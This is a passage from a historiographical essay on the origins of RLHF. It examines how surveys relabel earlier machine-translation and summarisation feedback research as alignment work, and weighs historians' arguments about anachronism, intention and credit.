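Lambert and colleagues' account is doubtful even as a history of OpenAI. Christiano recalls that he and Radford built a prototype with language in mid-2017, before Leike's paper existed. Christiano also had alignment in mind, so Lambert and colleagues are right about the motive but wrong about the starting point. Outside OpenAI, the Heidelberg and Darmstadt groups were training text systems on human judgements in 2018 for reasons unrelated to value alignment.

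The omission weakens Lambert and colleagues' own argument that preferences are hard to turn into a single number, because it leaves out strong evidence for it. Researchers applied reinforcement learning to text from 2015, between the work on robots and the work on chatbots, and they ran into this problem with Salesforce's broken summaries and eBay's useless star ratings.

Lambert and colleagues say their historical section isn't meant as a survey. They notice a similar gap in the RLHF literature, which rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning even though it is closely related to RLHF. They attribute this to "the engineering path" by which a stable version of RLHF emerged. The same explanation may well hold for translation. Tracing ChatGPT back through the systems its engineers built on leads to InstructGPT, then to the GPT-2 experiment and then to the Atari work. This history leaves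 out the Heidelberg work because OpenAI's engineers did not build on Heidelberg's system.

However, Lambert and colleagues cite the survey by Fernandes and colleagues for variations on feedback methods, so their readers can find the missing papers through that survey.

### A survey that counts translation as RLHF

Fernandes and colleagues give the earlier papers the most space of the six. Some of the survey's authors came from the translation world, and one of the affiliations is the translation company Unbabel. They define feedback as a function,

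$$h: X \times Y_1 \times \dots \times Y_n \to F$$

which takes an input from $X$ and one or more outputs and returns a judgement of some kind. With $n = 1$ and $F$ the numbers from 1 to 5, this describes a star rating on a translation. With $n = 2$ and a ranking as the result, it describes a choice between two summaries. Nothing in the definition depends on who collected the judgement, when, or why, so an eBay shopper and an OpenAI labeller are doing the same thing.

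They then sort papers by how researchers used the feedback. The eBay study appears in several places, including under numerical feedback because of the stars, under imitation because Kreutzer and colleagues trained on the five-star translations, and under reinforcement learning because Kreutzer and colleagues used shoppers' search queries as a reward. The authors say that the reinforcement learning methods, including those with a reward model, are together "commonly known as" RLHF. By that usage, the eBay query experiment counts as RLHF, as do APRIL and the paper by Böhm and colleagues.

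Fernandes and colleagues correct the usual story in one respect by describing the Darmstadt work before the GPT-2 experiment, which is the order in which they were published. They then write that Ziegler and colleagues "proposed a similar approach" with additions such as the KL penalty. This account might wrongly suggest that OpenAI took its approach from Darmstadt.

The survey is less reliable on the details. It says Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the star ratings and used them "to improve the model", but they found no benefit from the ratings. It also says Gao and colleagues used feedback that other researchers had collected. Böhm and colleagues did this, but Gao and colleagues gathered their own comparisons for APRIL, mostly from simulated readers. The survey's first examples of reward models built to improve text date from 2019, but the Heidelberg group had trained one on students'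 judgements in 2018.

When a later survey cites an old result, it can also change what the result seems to be about. The survey by Fernandes and colleagues cites the Salesforce summariser built by Paulus and colleagues to show that automatic scores fail "especially when models are optimized for them". Soon afterwards it brings in Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Salesforce's results support that reading, but Paulus and colleagues had drawn a narrower conclusion, about ROUGE alone, which the survey doesn't mention.

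### Alignment by heading, definition and category

None of the six accounts states that the Heidelberg or Darmstadt researchers were working on alignment, but a reader could easily conclude that they were.

Ouyang and colleagues mention translation under the heading "Research on alignment and learning from human feedback". Read strictly, the heading can cover two kinds of research, and they put translation in the second by describing it as work with "human feedback as a reward". But they don't say which papers belong to which kind, or why translation researchers wanted feedback. Someone who skims the page will see Kreutzer's name under "alignment" and won't learn that she wanted cheaper training data.

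A definition can have the same effect when readers combine it with a claim from another paper. Ouyang and colleagues list RLHF among "techniques to align models with human intentions". Kaufmann and colleagues call it "a promising approach to enhance alignment", though they add that its effectiveness is in dispute. Fernandes and colleagues count the eBay query experiment as RLHF. A reader who combines these statements might conclude that the eBay experiment was an attempt to align a model, though none of these researchers wrote that. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the definition describes one use of RLHF and people can also use it for other purposes.

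The survey by Fernandes and colleagues comes closest to relabelling older papers as alignment work. "The purpose of collecting feedback", they write, "is to *align* the model's behavior" with some goal. Their examples include a commercial translation system that must not garble business-critical information. They say that researchers have studied this objective "extensively in the AI safety and alignment literature". They then sort older papers using a division from Bai and colleagues, who had split the task of aligning an assistant into making it helpful and making it harmless. They put Kreutzer's translation ratings under helpfulness, reasoning that a good translation is probably useful.

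Fernandes and colleagues' survey places a 2018 study, by Kreutzer and colleagues at eBay, in a 2022 scheme for aligning chatbots. They partly acknowledge the mismatch when they say that most of the works consider the scheme's factors "implicitly". The scheme is a reasonable way to organise a survey, but Fernandes and colleagues supplied the alignment purpose themselves. Kreutzer and colleagues had written about cheap and abundant feedback.

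"Align" has also become an everyday verb in this literature. In their introduction, Fernandes and colleagues say that human feedback can "steer the system in alignment with desired outcomes or goals", citing two classics of cybernetics from 1943 and 1948. They mean only that feedback brings a system closer to a target. Lambert similarly describes one stage of training modern chatbots as the one in which developers "align to human preferences", and he gives a chapter to "direct-alignment algorithms", which train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When "align" means only fitting a model to what people prefer, a writer can apply it to a translation system without making any claim about safety, but a reader who knows the word from safety research may think the writer is making one.

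The same authors also use "alignment" more narrowly, in ways that would exclude the earlier papers. Lambert lists summarisation and "alignment" as separate early applications of RLHF, and puts the second in quotation marks. Bai and colleagues use both the broad and the narrow sense in one paper. In a footnote they call OpenAI's collection of summary comparisons "alignment-related data". In their experiments they treat the same comparisons as an example of a "specialized skill", and train a preference model on them together with their own data to check that "alignment training" and the skill do not interfere with each other.

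The InstructGPT paper treats translation as an ability that alignment training can harm. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including French-to-English translation, and they called the loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in, much as Google and Salesforce had kept some maximum-likelihood training when they trained on automatic scores.

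## What the translation researchers said after 2019

Later writers mostly left the translation papers out of the history of RLHF, or gave them a purpose not stated in the papers. A few of the translation researchers have since described the work themselves. Their accounts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, are better evidence of what they had in mind, because until then nobody gained much credit for being early to RLHF.

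### Kreutzer's thesis

In her doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, submitted at Heidelberg in January 2020, Julia Kreutzer asks how and when weak feedback can improve a translation system. Weak feedback is anything less than a correct translation, such as a rating. She has in mind people who use translations on Facebook or eBay. They know less than professional translators, but they can tell whether a sentence makes sense, point out an obvious mistake, or say whether the translation served their purpose. She wants them to be able to adapt a system to their own needs without supplying correct translations.

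She adds that "from a broader perspective" such feedback provides "a technique for humans to control their output", meaning the output of machine learning models. This is the closest she comes to a purpose that a safety researcher would share. Christiano, for example, was still calling his own problem "AI control" in 2016. But she makes only this one remark before turning to the star ratings at Facebook and eBay, and she doesn't mention AI safety in her introduction or conclusion. In the conclusion she calls one way of using ratings "safer", but she means that a company should check its ratings before training on them.

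In NAVER LABS Europe's notice for her July 2020 talk, *Reinforcement learning with human feedback for neural machine translation*, she asks how a user can teach a translation system to produce better output, and how the system can learn efficiently from the user's feedback. The University of Maryland announced a talk by her with the same abstract. Neither notice mentions safety or alignment.

The thesis describes three obstacles. First, in the human-feedback experiments it reviews, systems chose among three to five actions, whereas a translation system may choose each word from hundreds of thousands. Second, a score for a whole sentence does not show which words raised or lowered it. Third, the feedback is noisy, so it may not reflect what people want from the final translation.

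Safety researchers worried about that too, but Kreutzer treats it as a measurement problem. She proposes filtering out unreliable raters, designing the rating form carefully, and inferring the reward from whether a translation helped someone finish a task, as in the eBay search experiment.

Much of the thesis is about what feedback costs. In one study, translators marked the wrong words in some translations and corrected others. Marking took far less effort and still improved the system. In another, Kreutzer and Riezler added a second network, the regulator, which decided what kind of help the translation system should ask for. They rewarded the regulator for the improvement in translation divided by the cost of the help. The help was simulated feedback, and the regulator learned its strategy on TED talks. They then tried it on books:

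| Training on books | BLEU | Human effort, relative to full corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.19 | None |
| Full corrections | 14.87 | 100% |
| Weak feedback | 14.74 | 9% |
| The system's own translations | 14.73 | None |
| Regulator choosing corrections or weak feedback | 15.00 | 14% |
| Regulator that could also choose the system's own translations | 14.80 | 4% |

Kreutzer and Riezler's regulator did slightly better than full corrections for about a seventh of the effort. During training on TED talks, the version that could let the system learn from its own translations usually did so, because that took no human effort. Someone who worries about systems pursuing the wrong goal would want people to keep checking them, whereas this regulator learned to consult people as little as it could while still improving the system. The difference from Christiano's team is partly one of emphasis,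 since they also tried to save people's time, but Kreutzer and Riezler made that saving part of the reward.

### How she described her neighbours

In 2020, Kreutzer reviewed earlier systems that learned from people, including TAMER, COACH and Christiano's work on Atari games. She described the Atari researchers as "aiming for faster convergence with less human effort". They did want to save effort, but she left out that their paper opened with the danger of misaligned goals. She attributed her own field's aims to safety researchers, and later writers would do the reverse when describing her papers. Neither is sinister, since people who review other work tend to describe the part they can use.

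Her main objection is that none of these groups had systematically studied how reliable the feedback was, so it was unclear what the human reward expressed, or whether another reward, or training without any feedback, would have done as well. That is a good question, and it applies to her own translation results too. In the experiment on books, training on the system's own translations raised BLEU as much as weak feedback did, although the edit rate was 0.7 points better with weak feedback.

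She also separates two kinds of translation research that others later confused. Ranzato, Bahdanau and their colleagues used reinforcement learning to make better use of the reference translations they had, while the Heidelberg researchers wanted to improve translation where there were no references. OpenAI's papers of 2020 and 2022 missed this distinction and so misdescribed Bahdanau's system.

She writes of her own area, "There is no prior work on RL from human feedback for MT." She made this claim to priority before RLHF was famous. She was writing for examiners, who expect a thesis to be original, so self-interest may have shaped this claim too. Still, she calls the Maryland paper concurrent with Heidelberg's neural work and describes its noise experiments as simulations.

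Her conclusion is surprisingly doubtful about a method that would be famous within three years. Ordinary training on a system's own translations had proved hard to beat, and she thought companies might prefer such simple techniques to reinforcement learning.

### A complaint about OpenAI's evidence

In November 2020, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence published a short overview of learning from the records of deployed language systems. By then Kreutzer worked at Google and Lawrence at the electronics company NEC. Companies collect ratings, clicks and corrections, use them once to check a system, and then forget them, which the three called a "lost opportunity". They wanted developers to train systems on these records, and reinforcement learning researchers to test their algorithms on language.

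The researchers write a good deal about risk, but they mean risk to a product. They warn that users may give hostile or unrepresentative feedback, and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be offensive. They therefore recommend that companies store the feedback and train on it later, instead of updating the system while people use it.

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence write that in the real world there is "rarely a clearly defined single reward function" that a system could simply optimise. Christiano and colleagues had started from the same difficulty and drawn a lesson about misaligned machines. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence instead conclude that researchers should study user interfaces, because the form in which people give feedback affects the reward that a system learns.

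Kreutzer and colleagues also criticise OpenAI, saying that researchers had "advertised" learning from comparisons for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating how reliable the comparisons were. As written, this is wrong, because both of OpenAI's summarisation papers had reported how often labellers agreed. The complaint is fairer if it means that OpenAI, unlike Heidelberg, had not published a careful test of comparisons against ratings.

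The overview is also out of date on how much bias a reward model introduces when it replaces people's feedback. It lists this as its last open question, but Stiennon and colleagues, whom it cites, had just measured one such effect, in which summaries got worse as the predicted reward rose.

The three also came to state their own result more strongly. In the 2018 study, agreement was only slightly higher for standardised ratings than for comparisons (0.28 against 0.24), and students found comparing slightly easier. Kreutzer's thesis is close to this, describing comparisons as "only slightly weaker" in reliability. The overview, however, states that the common belief that comparisons are easier to judge "turned out to be false", and gives figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons.

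Those figures are real, but they come from data that the researchers had filtered to raise agreement. In another version of the study's data, comparisons came out slightly ahead, which the overview omits. The result lost these qualifications within two years, when no fame was at stake, so readers should expect at least as much simplification in recollections written after ChatGPT.

The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" was meanwhile becoming more prominent in their writing. Kreutzer had used it in the thesis to describe one of her contributions. Heidelberg University's list of her publications, *Dr. Julia Kreutzer*, includes the 2020 version of the overview under a title beginning "Learning from Human Feedback". A workshop published it in August 2021 under a title beginning "Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". The phrase may have been turning into the name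 of a method, or the new title may just have been more exact.

### Claims to have been early

Kreutzer later joined Cohere for AI, Cohere's research arm. On her personal website, as of April 2026, she sums up her doctorate as turning weak signals from users into improvements to a translation system, and adds in brackets "=RLHF before it was cool".

In the joke, she claims that the work resembled RLHF and came early. She does not claim that OpenAI learned anything from it, or call it alignment. Although the label is new, she gave the same purpose in 2020, which makes the description easier to trust.

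Khanh Nguyen, who led the Maryland study, has made a firmer claim. In 2023 Stephen Casper and others published a long survey of the problems with RLHF. Their announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, calls RLHF "the central alignment technique" for current AI systems. It credits researchers in safety, ethics and human-computer interaction with demonstrating RLHF's problems for years, but does not mention translation there.

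Nguyen replied that the survey lacked several key citations and listed papers of his own. In *All of Khanh Nguyen's Comments + Replies*, which collects his Alignment Forum posts, he claims the 2017 study was the first to show that text generators could learn from noisy ratings. Casper thanked him and said the survey's team would consider adding the papers.

Nguyen may well be right if the claim is specifically about noisy ratings. Maryland added realistic noise, but the Heidelberg group had trained translation systems on simulated ratings since 2015, so Maryland was not the first to train a text generator on ratings. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* also trained its network on simulated ratings, as its title indicates, rather than on ratings from people.

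Kreutzer's "no prior work" and Nguyen's "first" can therefore both be true, because she was counting work with real people and he was counting simulations. Deciding who was first requires choosing between those definitions, but whether OpenAI took anything from either group would remain an open question.

Nguyen connects the old work with safety more strongly on his website than anyone else does in their testimony. In a version from April 2024, he says that he has worked on RLHF "since the pre-LLM days" (before large language models) and cites the 2017 paper. He lists this work under a general goal of building agents that people can easily control, which he considers a necessary first step towards AI that is safe and useful enough to benefit society. At the time he was a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence under Stuart Russell, who had written about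 the value alignment problem in 2014.

One participant, Nguyen, did come to see his 2017 translation paper as part of a programme for safe AI, although he does not use the word "alignment" on his website. The website is weak evidence of his aims in 2017, because it groups a decade of papers, including work on agents that ask questions, under a goal he holds now. The reason given in the 2017 paper is cheaper training data. Nguyen may already have held the larger goal privately or may have arrived at it later, and the website does not settle which. He moved to Berkeley years after OpenAI's first work on human preferences, so the move cannot help explain where RLHF came from.

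Riezler, Sokolov, Lawrence, Daumé, Boyd-Graber, Gao and Gurevych do not appear to have made any comparable statement since ChatGPT's release. Researchers seldom explain in public why they wrote an old paper, so their silence is not evidence for either answer.

### How translation systems came to be "aligned"

In Kreutzer's thesis, "aligned" still has its older meanings. Training data consists of aligned sentences, and older systems depend on word alignments. She also uses the verb more loosely, to describe agreement between human feedback and automatic scores, rather than between a machine and its users' intentions. She had trained on people's ratings and then judged the results mainly by BLEU and similar scores. Where the two "did not align", as at eBay, the system failed to improve.

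In 2023, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues used the word "aligning" in the title of a paper, *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*. The paper describes RLHF as a recent technique and applies its ideas to translation. André Martins, who co-wrote it, had been the second examiner of Kreutzer's thesis, so he, at least, knew that people had been training translation systems on human feedback for years.

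They use automatic quality metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, to select training data, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and to choose the best of several finished translations. The aim is better translation, and the title would describe the paper equally well with "improving" in place of "aligning".

Other papers took up the language of preferences. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), Xu, Sharaf and colleagues train a language model to favour the better of two translations of the same sentence. Amr Sharaf had led Maryland's paper for the 2017 shared task, so a researcher from the earlier work was now using the newer vocabulary. The "preferences" come from automatic metrics that score the translations, so the word here describes a form of training data and doesn't require that a person preferred either translation.

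Kreutzer's own later papers use "alignment" too. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, opens by presenting RLHF as the form AI alignment takes in large language models. It argues for returning to REINFORCE, the simple policy gradient method she had built her translation systems on. But its statement about alignment concerns language models in 2024, and she has not applied it to her thesis.

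The wording probably changed because translation moved to large language models. Researchers who adopted those models also adopted their terminology, and by then "alignment" was the usual name for training on preferences. The aim in these papers changed much less than the wording, since researchers still judged success by whether the translations were better.

The one change of substance gave readers less control. Kreutzer wanted people reading a translation to be able to correct the system and adapt it to their own needs. In the newer papers, the reward comes from a metric trained on existing annotator ratings, and a reader who dislikes the result cannot change it. If alignment means making a system do what its users intend, the 2020 work had at least as good a claim to the word as the newer papers that use it, even though it did not use the word itself.

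## Arguments for and against calling the earlier work alignment

The newer translation papers use the word "alignment", which suggests a general argument for applying it to the older ones. If alignment means making a system do what people want, then learning from readers' ratings is a way of aligning a translation system, even if its designers called it personalisation or weak feedback. Few people object when historians say that Mendel studied genetics, although the word was coined after his death.

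### Definitions that let the work in or keep it out

Much depends on that "if". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values until somebody has to say whose values, and how to measure them. In one footnote, Kirk and colleagues list a dozen or so rival meanings. Whether systems that learned from people's judgements count as alignment depends on which one a writer picks:

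| What alignment is about | Does it cover the earlier work? |
|---|---|
| What people want | Yes, and a great deal else |
| Stated preferences | Yes, where people rated or compared outputs |
| Revealed preferences | Yes, for eBay's search queries |
| Idealised preferences, usually those people would have if better informed | Hardly, since raters gave the opinions they had |
| A system's motives | Only if a translation network has motives |
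| Human values | Hardly, unless good translation counts as one |
| Risks to humanity's far future | No |

MIRI's original definition, with its smarter-than-human systems, also gives a clear no.

The datasets that Kirk and colleagues discuss show how broadly the term "alignment" is now used. They sort alignment data by whether the collectors named the qualities they wanted, and by whether they told annotators what those qualities meant. OpenAI's labellers judged the overall quality of summaries but had detailed instructions. A Stanford dataset built from Reddit upvotes is at the other extreme, with no real guidance of either kind. eBay's star ratings would belong in the same category, since nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, so anyone who accepts the upvotes as alignment data needs a reason to exclude the star ratings.

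The obvious argument against calling the earlier work alignment concerns its purpose. Kirk and colleagues describe a literature that collects feedback "under the motivation of 'alignment'", and the oldest papers they cite as its early work are OpenAI's from 2019 and 2020. The eBay researchers wanted better product titles. Reddit's users were not motivated by alignment when they voted, but the people who turned the votes into a dataset may have been.

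The earlier work most easily counts as alignment under the broadest definition, but that definition includes too much. Kirk and colleagues count demonstrations, which are human-written examples of what a system should produce, among the signals for alignment. A reference translation is surely a demonstration. By that standard, training a translation system by ordinary maximum likelihood is alignment, and IBM was already doing it in 1990. Someone could accept this, but the label would then no longer distinguish the groups that trained systems on ratings from the rest of the field.

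A narrower definition would cover only systems that learn a goal from people's judgements because nobody can write the goal down. This definition best separates alignment from ordinary training. It covers Christiano's backflipping robot and the Darmstadt summarisers, whose designers complained that neither ROUGE nor a hand-made formula captured what readers wanted. It excludes the five groups that trained systems to raise BLEU or ROUGE scores. It fits the Heidelberg group's work rather poorly, because that group wanted ratings mainly as a cheaper substitute for reference translations.

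Calling a project alignment research also usually implies something about its purpose, not just that the resulting system was aligned. A project may therefore produce an aligned system without being alignment research, just as people can build a safe bridge without doing safety research.

### Butterfield on likeness and lineage

The case against the label comes mainly from historians, who have argued about this kind of mistake for almost a century. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) attacked accounts of English history that treat Protestants and Whigs as the party of progress because their ideas look like ours. He wrote that a historian who keeps the present in mind looks for likenesses and finds them, then mistakes a misleading analogy for a "root" or an "anticipation" of the twentieth century. Such a historian draws a line through the likenesses, for example from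 Luther to modern liberty, and takes it for a chain of causes, forgetting that the line is "merely a mental trick of his".

Butterfield thought this mistake came in when somebody abridged the story and needed a rule for what to leave out, not while specialists were absorbed in their research. Keeping only what is "important from our point of view" is a convenient rule, but it changes the story as well as shortening it. Modern liberty came out of a clash between parties, and often neither had wanted the result.

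He contrasted asking whom we should thank for religious liberty with asking why people in the sixteenth century were so given to persecution. The equivalents here would be asking who invented RLHF and asking why translation researchers in 2015 wanted ratings. The second question soon leads to click logs, the cost of hiring translators and, a little later, lectures at German universities, all of which someone who asks the first can miss.

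Describing Kreutzer's group as pioneers of alignment may also make reinforcement learning seem more central to translation research than it was. Kreutzer ended her thesis suspecting that companies would prefer simpler techniques.

The same argument counts against leaving the translation papers out to avoid relabelling them. Butterfield's whig historian follows a "principle of exclusion", dropping whatever has no direct bearing on the present. A history of RLHF that keeps only the work that led to ChatGPT follows much the same principle.

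Butterfield accepted that studying the past with reference to the present might be unobjectionable "if its implications are carefully considered", and in some sense inescapable. The historian of science Rupert Hall went further, arguing that historians of science cannot follow Butterfield's rules. Hall's view is plausible in this case, because few people would compare Heidelberg's translation studies with Darmstadt's summarisers today if ChatGPT had not made their methods interesting.

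Jardine (2003), another historian of science, points out that historians already had clearer words for the faults Butterfield called "Whig". One was "anachronistic", which could mean putting something in the wrong period, like the clock in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, or describing an event in light of its later consequences. Calling a 2018 translation study "alignment" risks the second kind of anachronism, because a writer may be describing the study by what RLHF later became. It avoids the first kind, because the word already had its safety sense by then.

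### Skinner on what an author could have meant

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, made a stricter argument about intentions. *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (Skinner, 1969) discusses Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who contrasted a ruler's executive role with the people's legislative role. Modern scholars debated whether to credit him with the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner objected that Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a debate "whose terms were unavailable to him". The doctrine grew out of a reading of Roman history first proposed some two centuries after his death. Marsilius had taken his remarks from Aristotle and was not writing about political freedom.

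The abstract of Skinner's article states the general rule. We cannot describe people as doing something if they could not have understood the description.

The rule applies less strongly to the translation researchers than to Marsilius, and less strongly the later they were writing. In 2015 a translation researcher was unlikely to have come across the safety sense of "alignment", but by 2018 the Heidelberg group had read and used Christiano's paper. They could have said that they were working on the same problem, so what they could have meant is no longer in question.

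The part of Skinner's argument that applies to 2018 is his advice to recover what an author meant to communicate to the audience of the time. The reliability study was written for a computational linguistics conference, and its message was that researchers should check how reliable their raters are before training on the ratings. This is fairly strong evidence against calling the study alignment research, even if the researchers knew about alignment.

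Skinner also wrote that "failing presupposes trying", which applies to blame as well as credit. It would be unfair to say that the eBay researchers failed to recognise the alignment problem when their reward model overrated faulty translations, because they were looking for a usable training signal and found they did not have one.

Fernández-Sebástian doubts whether historians may apply a classification to an earlier era when it arose from particular circumstances. "Alignment" is such a classification, since it arose from worries about very capable AI. But the gap in this case is only a few years, and most of the people involved are still working.

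Jardine has defended a more permissive rule, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Winch. *Jardine on benign and vicious* (2012), a blog post about Jardine's papers, quotes the rule that the categories we apply to past work "should not be at odds with the entire range of the significances" that people then attached to it. A new category therefore has to agree with something the work meant at the time, but not with everything.

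The Heidelberg group's work passes this test if "alignment" means fitting a system to its users, because the group wrote of adapting translation to its users and, in Kreutzer's thesis, of human control over a model's output. It fails if "alignment" means stopping AI from pursuing dangerous goals, because the group never attached that significance to the work in print. The test therefore can't settle the dispute until a writer has said which sense they mean.

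According to the blogger, Jardine did not want any single rule to settle the question. *Post script on Jardine on anachronism* (2012) quotes him asking historians to be "less ready to fall for arguments which exclude whole ranges of investigation as anachronistic". He also thought that a phrase such as "in modern terminology" could signal that a category fits only partly. Both sides should be able to accept the sentence "In modern terminology, the Heidelberg group aligned a translation system with students' ratings", provided the next sentence gives the group's own reasons.

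### Merton on discoveries that several people make

Even if the label is fair to the researchers' intentions, it may wrongly suggest that later alignment work grew out of theirs. Scientists working independently often make similar discoveries, and two sociologists listed about 150 cases in 1922. Merton (1963) collected arguments about this pattern in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought such cases suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem.

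The conditions for independent discovery held for RLHF. The policy gradient and the Bradley–Terry model were decades old, neural networks had only recently become able to write passable sentences, and everyone who used them had to make do with scores like BLEU and ROUGE. One would therefore expect the groups' systems to resemble each other closely even if none was derived from another. The case is not a pure example of what Merton described, because by 2018 the groups were reading some of each other's papers.

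Merton later used the term "adumbrationism" for the habit of searching old writings for faint versions of an idea that somebody else has since made important. Such a search relies mostly on hindsight. A reader who knows InstructGPT immediately sees a reward model in the Heidelberg study, which in 2018 would have looked like a study of whether students rate translations consistently.

This objection to calling that study early RLHF is weak, because the study clearly resembles RLHF. The objection is stronger against calling the study alignment work, because the reader has to infer a concern with AI's goals from scattered remarks about users' needs.

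Merton would still have wanted historians to compare the groups. He studied such cases to see that scientists far apart respond to the same pressures, not "to ask who said it first". The comparison requires a name for all the groups, and "feedback learning" is less loaded than "alignment" because it covers Heidelberg, Darmstadt and OpenAI without implying what any of them were worried about. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers and treats work from before large language models as the "past" of learning from human feedback.

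### What the label can distort

The eBay researchers wanted cheap training data, and scarce data and bad metrics drove most of the other work too. Calling this work alignment research obscures those reasons. If a writer uses the term for the eBay study, a reader will assume that somebody at eBay was worried about what AI systems value.

Defenders of the label can reply that researchers with practical motives may also care about what people want. OpenAI's papers gave both kinds of reason. Defenders can also argue that motive shouldn't decide whether an experiment counts as alignment work, since it would be strange to apply the label to an experiment at OpenAI but not to much the same experiment in Darmstadt.

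That is a good reply about a single experiment, but motives also affect what researchers do next. OpenAI's researchers saw summarisation as practice for supervising more capable systems, while the Darmstadt group proposed moving on to other language tasks. A historian who ignores motives can still describe the research as it stood in September 2019, but will struggle to explain why the two groups had different plans.

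The translation researchers and the safety researchers also had little to do with each other. They had different employers and funders and wrote mostly for different readers. Calling the earlier work alignment can give the impression that the two groups shared meetings, money and arguments.

The best argument for calling the earlier work alignment is that the word has never named one community. MIRI's logicians, Russell's group at Berkeley and OpenAI's engineers had different methods and employers, yet people use the word for all of them. Similarly, cancer research includes surgeons and geneticists who never meet, and the shared name does no harm. The translation researchers also had some contact with the safety researchers.

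Calling the earlier work alignment hides a useful explanation. OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment ran into trouble with its labellers a year after the Heidelberg group had complained that such research neglected the reliability of human judges. If the two groups belonged to one field, OpenAI would look careless. The trouble makes more sense if they worked in neighbouring fields and cited each other's papers without having to answer each other's objections.

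The third distortion, described by Butterfield, is to treat work done in parallel as a line of descent. Listing the papers by date under one heading makes BLEU training seem to lead to simulated ratings, then to human ratings, then to ChatGPT. The order is correct, but it doesn't show that each step caused the next. According to Skinner, the error happens when a later argument reminds a historian of an earlier one, and the historian supposes that the later author had the earlier one in mind and begins to speak of "influence".

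Defenders can fairly say that calling the earlier work alignment classifies it without claiming that later alignment research descended from it. Some lines of influence did exist, but the documented ones do not run the way the label suggests. The formula for learning from comparisons, for instance, went from safety research to Heidelberg. The link between Montréal's translation system and OpenAI's KL penalty passed through a tune-writing network, a fair example of the "curious mediations" that Butterfield said historians find only when they go into detail.

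The objection about motives is the hardest of the three to answer, because "research" implies an aim and the authors stated theirs. A writer can avoid the other two with a sentence on where the researchers worked and what they took from each other.

### Who gains from the label, and who loses

The label also changes who gets credit, and it can do so in opposite directions.

Calling the earlier work alignment can make alignment research look older and broader. Without the translation papers, the field's first years consist largely of essays, research agendas and experiments on games. The papers would add trials on more than a million of Amazon's product descriptions and on eBay's customers, with money from the German state. That record would be useful to anyone who wants to show that alignment is practical, mainstream science, but it would mean taking credit for trials run by people who were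 not accountable to the field or guided by its ideas.

Christiano's team published a neural reward model fitted to people's comparisons in 2017, before any translation group had one, and described the safety purpose at the time. It is therefore also wrong to conclude from the translation and summarisation papers that RLHF, the best-known alignment technique, is ordinary language engineering, or that safety researchers just gave a grander name to what translation researchers were already doing to save money. The translation work does show that people can want such a method without a safety motive.

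In a comment under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, someone who appears to be Christiano himself questions how much difference the safety researchers made, saying he is "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". He gives the example of John Schulman, whose team he thinks built ChatGPT. He argues that Schulman, who worked on reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. If people had not adopted RLHF, he thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well.

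This belief was convenient for Christiano, because he was answering critics who thought RLHF had done harm, and people deserve less blame, as well as less credit, for something that others would have done anyway. His example is also a colleague at OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would have done. The Heidelberg and Darmstadt papers are better evidence for his claim. Heidelberg's more successful reward model did not use his formula, and Darmstadt's paper appeared before OpenAI's.

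The earlier work supports only part of the claim, however. Both groups used small systems and at most a few thousand human judgements, and neither was trying to build a general assistant. Somebody would very likely have trained text generators on a learned model of human judgement, but it is much less certain that they would have done it as early or at OpenAI's scale.

OpenAI's researchers recorded other sources for the main parts of their method, which weakens the argument that recognition of the translation researchers is overdue. The translation papers might seem to be an example of what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", which Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit* explains as a field absorbing an idea so completely that people stop naming its source. But that would require the field to have taken the idea from those papers.

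Merton observed that few scientists stay calm on learning that their best work is "only" a rediscovery, and calling the earlier work alignment invites people to say that of both sides' work. The label may also credit the translation researchers for the wrong thing. The Heidelberg group's most distinctive contribution was to ask whether the people giving feedback agreed with one another and were consistent in their own judgements, and a history that credits the group as early alignment researchers can easily leave that question out.
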